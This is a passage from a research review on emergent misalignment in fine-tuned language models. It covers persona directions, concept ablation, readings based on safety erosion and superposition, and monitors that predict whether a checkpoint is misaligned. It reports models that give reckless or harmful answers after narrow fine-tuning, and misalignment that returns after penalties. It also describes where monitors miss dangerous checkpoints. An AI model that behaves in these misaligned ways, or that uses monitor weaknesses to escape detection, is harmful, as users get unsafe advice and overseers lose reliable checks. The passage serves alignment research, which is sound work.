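Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser may itself be part of the persona. The removal might also prevent the model from representing any bad character. A third possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice by other means while the subspace was missing, and the original model's cautious values overrode that learning when the subspace was restored for testing. Repeating the tests with the subspace still removed would show whether the model had learned to give bad advice.

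The model hardly uses the random subspace, so a fairer control would remove four directions that are unrelated to character, such as those for topic or sentence length, but that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace.

Drake and Eberstadt found a less complete effect, but without the same drawback. According to Nadaf, they removed a persona direction while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code, and the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model kept the coding skill it was learning, which suggests that the transfer can be reduced without losing the narrow behaviour, at least in this case.

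It is also hard to know how widely these results apply. Nadaf, working alone, studied one 14-billion-parameter model, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model with a 0% misalignment rate can still give misaligned answers when the prompt contains a certain cue. The lack of reckless answers to financial questions makes this less likely here, but other cues might trigger misalignment.

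### Adding the direction

Nadaf also ran the opposite experiment on the model that had received no harmful training. He added the first of the four persona directions to every token at the same three layers. A dose of 0.3 means the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
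| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers were coherent at these doses. At a dose of 0.5, fewer than 5% were coherent, so the misalignment rate at that dose is not very informative.

The direction is clearly enough to cause broadly misaligned answers, which is perhaps not very surprising, since Nadaf obtained it by telling the model that the speaker was reckless. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning causes misalignment through this direction. Showing that would require measuring how far fine-tuning moves the activations along the direction and testing whether a dose of that size causes as much misalignment as fine-tuning does. If the fine-tuned shift corresponds to a dose of only 0.1, for example, this direction alone would not explain a rate of 27.7%.

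Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it means the direction still has some influence in a model whose later training was different.

### Why the same removal fails on the weights

Stopping the adapter from writing into the persona subspace barely changed the misalignment rate, though one might expect it to help too if the subspace carries the misalignment. Nadaf tested this by removing the subspace from the gradient of the adapter's output matrix B instead of from the activations. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with this gradient filter, compared with 26.7% without it.

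Filtering a direction out of an adapter's output can have a different effect from removing it from later activations, because the layers in between transform what the adapter writes. Suppose the persona direction is (0, 1) at layer 24, an adapter at layer 10 writes along (1, 0), and a layer in between copies part of the first coordinate into the second. Filtering only (0, 1) out of the adapter's output has no effect, since the adapter never writes in that direction. The activation at layer 24 still shifts along (0, 1), and removing that direction there blocks the shift regardless of which earlier layer caused it.

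Soligo and colleagues had found something similar. Nadaf reports that in one of their models, the adapter's write direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction in the residual stream. The cosine between the two directions had risen to 0.42 at layer 40.

The persona subspace is somewhat relevant to the weights. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside it, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. He adapted fewer matrices in these experiments than in the activation experiments, so each result is best compared with its own control.

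Two adapters might change the activations in different directions early in the model and still produce much the same shift at layer 24, so a comparison of their weight updates could miss a direction that is easy to find in the activations.

### Removing chosen components of the change

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes directions in the same way but takes them from a model that is already misaligned. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They compared an original model with its misaligned fine-tuned version and used principal components or a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions. People then examined the candidates and chose which to remove during a second training run. The final model ran without the removal.

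Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The choice of components mattered, since Nadaf reports that removing the leading ones without examining them also eliminated the misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task.

The leading components evidently include directions needed for the narrow task as well as those involved in the misalignment. A high reconstruction cosine from 128 training components could therefore come mostly from harmless changes, such as learning to write code without commentary. Comparing the selected components would be more informative, but selecting them requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

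Penalties can be less reliable than complete removal. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified sparse autoencoder features that control misalignment and penalised changes in them during training. Nadaf reports that the misalignment had returned by the second pass through the data, apparently because training used other features or layers instead. With Nadaf's complete removal method, the misalignment rate after a second pass was 0.024%.

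Pushing activations away from a persona can increase misalignment instead of reducing it. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while subtracting random directions did not increase it. They repeated the result with three training seeds.

A simple calculation may explain this. Suppose fitting the bad advice requires activations to lie 1 unit further along the persona direction. If the researchers subtract 1 during training, the weights must learn a shift of 2, all of which remains when the subtraction stops. If they add 1 instead, the weights don't need to learn a shift. If they remove the direction completely, a shift along it cannot lower the loss, so training does not push the weights to produce one. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar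 explanation, in which the optimiser compensates for the subtraction. Adding persona vectors during training is already a known method of prevention.

### A persona inferred from the training data

Even if a direction causes misaligned answers, it can be hard to tell what it represents. It may represent traits of the speaker implied by the training data. A person who gives reckless financial advice is probably reckless about medicine too, and a model that learned such patterns from human text may change how it represents the assistant on every topic when it is fine-tuned on such advice.

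Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI gave the best-known evidence for this reading in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their average activity on 44 evaluation prompts increased after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each one to the original model's activations.

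Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, called a toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other features were active on sarcasm or satire.

The researchers also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Some of the features that control misalignment therefore become more active on both the training data and the evaluation prompts. This is more specific than a high cosine between mean shifts, because it identifies a part of the shared change that affects the answers.

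The persona reading can involve several characters rather than a single evil one. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes emergent misalignment as a change in character rather than a collection of mistakes. Nadaf reports that the paper found answers written in a particular character spread misalignment more than merely incorrect advice did, but notes that its evidence about activations is correlational.

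If the persona reading is right, evaluation shifts should point partly towards directions that distinguish speakers, and more so when the training data make the speaker look malicious. Drake and Eberstadt found a case that fits the first part. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with a rank-1 LoRA adapter and with full fine-tuning, then measured the cosine between each model's mean shift and a persona direction. The cosine was 0.17 for the LoRA model and −0.10 for the fully fine-tuned one. LoRA at low ranks gave 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

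Even at a cosine similarity of 0.17, the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the mean shift's squared length, so comparing whole shifts might barely detect it.

The reading also predicts that bad advice in several domains is stronger evidence about the speaker than the same amount in one. Nadaf's results are weak support for this at best. Nadaf split a fixed amount of bad data across four domains and compared training on this mixture with adding together four separately trained adapters. The mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the combined adapters did. But it also raised the log-probability of aligned answers, and the margin of misaligned over aligned answers was 9.2 nats lower for the mixture.

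### Erosion of earlier safety training

A second reading is that fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training rather than adding anything new. Giordani proposed this in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* after comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model and the chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. In his example, the base and fine-tuned models gave similar probabilities to the tokens of a harmful answer, while the chat model gave lower ones.

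He averaged the base and chat models' activations on insecure code over the first 64 tokens of the answer, then subtracted the base model's average from the chat model's. The resulting "alignment direction" is also a mean shift, but from chat training. The insecure-code model's position along this direction was close to the chat model's in the early layers and moved back towards the base model's in deeper layers.

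Giordani also compared the chat-training shifts on insecure code with those on toxic conversations, at the last layer. The second main direction for code was very similar to the first main direction for toxic conversations. He suggests that safe behaviour in different domains relies on shared directions, so weakening one of them by fine-tuning on insecure code would weaken safe behaviour in every domain.

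Under the erosion reading, fine-tuning shifts should therefore point in the opposite direction to the chat-training shifts, on both training and evaluation prompts. The main weakness of Giordani's evidence is that it lacks a comparison with a model fine-tuned on secure code, which might also move back towards the base model without becoming misaligned. Chat training changes format and tone as well as safety, and training a model to write plain code in every answer could reverse some of the changes in format and tone.

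Drake and Eberstadt separated drift back towards the unaligned model from movement along the persona direction, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles. The drift was large, but only movement along the persona direction was specific to emergent misalignment. In their models, the drift seems to be a common side effect of fine-tuning, and movement along the persona direction tracks the misalignment better.

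Results from models without safety training also count against the erosion reading. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary model. Safety training may still offer some protection, because when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, o3-mini became substantially more misaligned without safety training than with it.

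### Features that lie close together

A third possible explanation is superposition, which doesn't depend on a persona or earlier safety training. A model may represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so strengthening one feature also strengthens those with nearby directions.

Two features might have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If training adds 1 unit along the first, the activation also moves 0.6 units along the second, even though no training example involved the second feature. If the first feature represents insecure code and the second represents malice, training on insecure code would also move activations toward malice.

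Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues develop this idea in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026). They attribute the closeness of features to how often those features occur together in pretraining text. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi's team found that closeness predicts whether misalignment emerges. Nadaf points out that the team offers its derivation as an intuition and does not measure the gradients that are supposed to spill over.

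If this account is right, activations on evaluation prompts should shift most along the features closest to those that the training data strengthen. The features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o are more similar to one another than random features are. This fits the account, but the features would also be similar if they all represented kinds of bad character.

| Reading | Predicted shift on evaluation prompts | Main evidence | Main weakness |
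|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Towards directions that represent a reckless or malicious speaker | Adding such directions causes misalignment, and removing them reduces it | Removal can stop the narrow behaviour too |
| Erosion | Back along the shift that chat training produced | Deep activations move this way after training on insecure code | The movement is not specific, and models without safety training also become misaligned |
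| Superposition | Along the features nearest to the trained ones | Closeness predicts whether misalignment emerges | Minegishi and colleagues do not measure the spillover itself |

The readings are compatible. Persona features may lie close to insecure code, in which case superposition would explain how training affects them. Safety training may work partly by suppressing bad personas, so weakening that suppression would let them return.

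The educational version of the insecure code dataset could help separate the spillover and persona explanations. Its answers are the same as the original's, so if the shifts are simply spillover from features of the code, they should be similar on evaluation prompts. If they instead reflect a persona, the shift along persona directions should be smaller, because the user's request explains the vulnerabilities. The comparison would need a model in which the two datasets produce clearly different behaviour, as they did in GPT-4o but not in Nadaf's model.

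## Does the overlap predict which prompts will be answered differently?

A prompt's overlap with the training prompts may predict how harmful the model's answers will be after fine-tuning, but the evidence is thin. The conference abstract by Zhang and colleagues states that the overlap between activations on training and evaluation prompts, measured before fine-tuning, could explain each question's alignment score afterwards. Their full paper does not report that test. In it, they partly predict the scores from the original model's activations on the evaluation prompts alone, without using the overlap or the shifts. Other groups have used shifts or weight changes to predict whether a whole model is misaligned, but those predictions don't identify which prompts will bring the misalignment out.

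### The same shift can change one answer and not another

A model picks each token according to scores for all the possible next tokens, so the effect of a shift depends on how close those scores were before. Suppose an answer can begin in a safe or harmful way, and the safe opening leads by 5 points on one prompt and by 1 on another. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the harmful opening has a probability of 0.7% on the first prompt and 27% on the second. If fine-tuning lowers both leads by 2, the probabilities rise to 5% and 73%. The activation shifts could be identical on both prompts, but only the second prompt would usually get a harmful answer.

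Qu and Joe-Wong (2026) found that misalignment appears more readily when the fine-tuning and evaluation prompts have a similar functional structure, which fits the idea that overlap matters. But misalignment also appears more readily when a prompt leaves plenty of room for a coherent harmful answer, as "I feel bored" does, than when it leaves almost none, as with a request to convert miles to kilometres. The overlap between shifts may not reflect this difference.

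Answers can also change while much of the model's internal state stays the same. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines models that lose their safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning, and concludes that the internal representation of safety survives but changes in late MLP layers disrupt its path to the output. Comparing activations halfway through such a model could miss these later changes.

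### Predicting each question's score

Zhang and colleagues took the activation on each evaluation prompt at layer 64, before the narrow fine-tuning, and projected it onto 150 random directions. They squared each projection and used the 150 squares as predictors in a lasso regression, a linear regression that penalizes the size of its weights and so sets many of them to zero. The regression estimated the prompt's average harmlessness score after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

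They tested the regression on questions left out of the fit. The table gives the results for the original chat models, with typical (root-mean-square) error in points. The baseline predicts the average score for every question.

| Training data and questions | Questions | R², last token | R², token mean | Error, baseline | Error, last token | Error, token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, general | 1,414 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 26.5 | 20.6 | 19.7 |
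| Finance, harmfulness | 320 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 24.1 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| Insecure code, harmfulness | 320 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 20.8 |

As a check, they shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times and refitted the regression each time. The shuffled R² was typically just below zero. The real R² values had a p-value of about 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles.

Most of the remaining error is not due to noise in the scores. Each score is an average over 50 or 100 answers. For some of the more misaligned questions, the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 32 points, so the average of 50 answers has a standard error of only about 4.5 points.

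Shuffling rules out chance, but it doesn't show what information the regression uses. Activations reflect a prompt's topic, tone and format, so the regression may only learn that questions about revenge score lower than questions about recipes. A classifier given only the text might do as well. The results from the base models, which had no chat training, support this possibility. Their activations gave R² values of 0.27 to 0.48, about as good as the chat models' 0.22 to 0.52, so the useful information doesn't seem specific to the model that was fine-tuned. Activations from an unrelated language model would be a harder baseline to beat than the average score.

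The regression also predicts the score after fine-tuning rather than the change in score. If a question scored 70 both before and after, a prediction of 70 would count as a success even though the answers had not become more harmful. Adding the original chat model's score as a predictor would help separate harmfulness that was already present from any change after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' scores with those of the base models. The correlation averaged 0.30 on both large sets of questions, so the base models' scores account for about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores. A base model's answer to a question therefore seems to be a weaker guide than its activations on that question.

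A prompt's activation before fine-tuning doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data. Yet when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on different datasets, the pattern of high and low scores across questions differed. Something about the training data must therefore affect scores on individual questions, and the overlap between training and evaluation prompts is a plausible explanation. The regression can't test it because it uses neither the training prompts nor the activation shifts.

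### Why random directions carry information here

Random projections explained very little in the control for prompt overlap because the control combined them into one length, whereas the regression gives each projection its own weight.

The activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) have different squared projections onto the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are 4 and 1 for the first activation, and 1 and 4 for the second. Both pairs sum to 5, so the sum doesn't distinguish the activations. A regression that puts all its weight on the first square does, because it gives 4 for the first activation and 1 for the second.

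Kept separate, 150 random projections roughly preserve the angles between activations, so prompts that the model represents alike have similar predictors.

Squaring discards the sign of each projection, but this may lose less than it seems to. If every activation is a shared mean m plus a deviation r, then for a direction d

⟨m + r, d⟩² = ⟨m, d⟩² + 2⟨m, d⟩⟨r, d⟩ + ⟨r, d⟩²

The first term is the same for every prompt, and the second keeps the sign of the deviation. If ⟨m, d⟩ is 10, deviations of 1 and −1 give 11² = 121 and 9² = 81, which a regression can easily distinguish.

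### Predicting whether a checkpoint is misaligned

There is better evidence that shifts can reveal whether a model as a whole has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that their toxic persona feature can predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to seven traits at once and compares it with using a single persona vector for evil.

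Their seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. The monitor works as follows:

1. Give the original model system prompts that express a trait and others that contradict it. The difference between the average activations at the last prompt token is the trait's direction.
2. Every 10 training steps, compute the mean shift at the last token over 115 neutral prompts.
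3. Project that mean shift onto the seven directions, which gives seven numbers.
4. Use a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to estimate from those numbers how often the model gives misaligned answers to a separate set of 72 questions.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and Nghiem and colleagues call it dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers are misaligned. For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted a separate predictor on four datasets and tested it on three others. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, and 217 of those checkpoints were dangerous.

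| Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Length of the mean shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of the mean shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint ranks above a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Replacing the trait directions with seven random ones raised the share of missed checkpoints to 43.9%. With directions for stylistic qualities such as formality and humour, the share was 36.9%. The traits therefore carry relevant information, but the full set of seven is hardly necessary, since honesty alone reduced the share to 2.8%.

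The AUROC of 0.959 for length alone is perhaps the most important number for interpreting overlap. How far the activations moved ranks the checkpoints almost as well as anything about where they moved. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless maths problems and training on bad medical advice shifted the trait coordinates along nearly the same axis, with cosines of about 0.98, so the two could be distinguished by the distance of the shift but not by its direction. A high cosine between two shifts can therefore accompany either harmless or harmful behaviour.

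The distance that activations shift does not reliably predict misalignment by itself. In 24 further runs, Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on the same extreme-sports prompts with either reckless or harmless answers. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with 0% to 0.46% for the harmless ones. Yet in Llama, the harmless data shifted activations 72% as far as the reckless data did. The monitor still distinguished the two sets of Llama runs fairly well, predicting a misalignment rate for the harmless runs that was only 21% of its prediction for the reckless ones. Over all four models, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

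Training loss was a poor predictor here but a good one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They trained one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, and the final loss had a correlation of 0.75 with harmlessness on the 320 questions. The two results are compatible because a lower loss means the model has learned more of the bad behaviour when all the data are bad, but not when the data are harmless maths problems.

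The monitor usually detects misalignment as it appears rather than forecasting it. In four of the main test's 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. It also needs recalibrating when the setting changes. Predictors fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning, and a random forest fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint from Qwen2.5-14B. Refitting the forest on that model's own data lowered the miss rate to 16.4%.

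The labels are rather coarse, because each checkpoint gave only one answer per question. If all 72 answers are scorable, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can change a checkpoint's label from safe to dangerous. The shifts were also measured on different prompts from the ones used to get the answers. This is fine for monitoring a model, but it means that the shift on a question can't be compared with the answer to the same question.

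### Small doses of bad data

Activations can shift a lot before the answers noticeably change. In one exploratory experiment, a researcher fine-tuned two small Llama models on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, with bad advice making up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the data. The comparison model was fine-tuned only on good advice. This is a better baseline than the original model because it controls for the ordinary effects of medical training.

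The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two models' layer-12 activations was already 28% of its full-dose value at a dose of 5%, and 45% at a dose of 10%. Language-model judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the full dose, or at doses of 50% and above when the prompts were chosen to bring out misalignment.

For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. A distance of 28% therefore corresponds to about 53% of the full angle, which makes the gap between activations and answers even wider. However, two models trained only on good advice with different random seeds would also differ somewhat. Measuring the distance between them would show how much of the 28% comes from the bad advice.

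The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are missing hidden misalignment. In the earlier example, lowering a safe opening's lead from 5 points to 4 raises the probability of a harmful opening only from 0.7% to 1.8%. A test with a few hundred answers could easily miss that increase, even though the activations had moved halfway to the point where the lead would be 3.

### Weight updates and safety-sensitive directions

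Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, predict which datasets will make a model less safe from a different kind of overlap. They compare the weight update with the directions in weight space to which safe answers are most sensitive. To find those directions, they compute the gradient g of the log-probability for each of 100 safe answers. If Δ is the weight update, their overlap score for one weight matrix is

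overlap score = average of ⟨g, Δ⟩²

after a random projection that makes the vectors small enough to handle. Each inner product estimates how much the update changes the log-probability of one safe answer, so the score estimates the average squared change.

Unlike the subspace overlap used for activation shifts, this score has no upper limit. Doubling the update quadruples the score, so a dataset could score highly just because training on it moved the weights further. The update's squared length would be a useful baseline. Because of the squaring, the score also doesn't show whether safe answers became more or less likely.

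The experiments cover seven datasets and two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with LoRA and full fine-tuning. A judge model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, the overlap score was clearly higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for three benign datasets.

The exception matters for one dataset of 100 ordinary instruction examples, selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. Full fine-tuning on them raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, while 100 random examples from the same source raised it to 1.76. The overlap score did not clearly separate the selected examples from the benign datasets, so it gave no clear warning when one would have been most useful.

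The overlap score also seems to follow the type of training data more closely than how harmful the model becomes. Full fine-tuning on harmless maths problems gave Qwen a harmfulness of 3.42, not far below the 3.78 from risky financial advice, but the maths problems belong to the group with substantially lower overlap.

Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why overlap at the start of training can be misleading. Even if the first update is at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions, the curvature of the training loss can bend later updates towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along those directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of the training time, and the damage grows at least as fast as its fourth power. If damage grew exactly at that rate, doubling the training time would multiply it by 16. Their overlap score avoids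 this problem by using the finished update, so it can warn developers only after training, though still before they test or release the model.

### Linking overlap to answers question by question

Zhang and colleagues state the most direct link for individual prompts in their abstract, but they give no figures there, and the link concerns activations before fine-tuning rather than shifts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports a related link in models trained with an instruction that explained the bad behaviour. Prompts are more likely to bring the behaviour back if they produce activations similar to those produced by that instruction. Similar wording only partly predicts this. This paper also compares activations rather than shifts. Nadaf also uses the first training step to make forecasts for individual questions, but these predict the probabilities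 of fixed answers from gradients.

Zhang and colleagues already have most of what a direct test of the shifts needs. For the same three combinations of model, data and questions, they measured both the shifts on the evaluation prompts and the harmlessness of the answers. The test would go roughly like this:

1. Score the original chat model's answers to every question, and subtract each question's score after fine-tuning. The difference is the quantity to predict.
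2. Predict it first without any shifts, from the original score, the question's topic and length, its activation before fine-tuning, and a rating of how much room it leaves for a harmful answer.
3. Add the shift's cosine with the mean training shift and its length along that mean, and measure how much the prediction improves on questions left out of the fit.
4. Repeat the third step with shifts from a model trained on good answers to the same training prompts. If those shifts predict the harm equally well, the overlap measures how easily a prompt's answer changes in general.

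The two Coder models allow a stricter comparison because one was fine-tuned on financial advice, the other on insecure code, and both answered the same 320 questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, and doing the same with the overlaps, cancels out anything about the question that affects both models equally. If overlap matters, the finance model should do worse, relative to its average, on questions whose shifts match the financial training better than the coding training.

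Another test would be to change a question's format but keep its topic. The Coder model trained on insecure code scored 83 for harmlessness on "I feel bored" in the plain format, but almost 100 with JSON or a template. On a question about making a quick buck, it scored 80 in the plain format, 97 with JSON and 74 with the template. If overlap predicts the answers, it should be highest for the lowest-scoring version of each question, which is the plain version of the first and the template version of the second.
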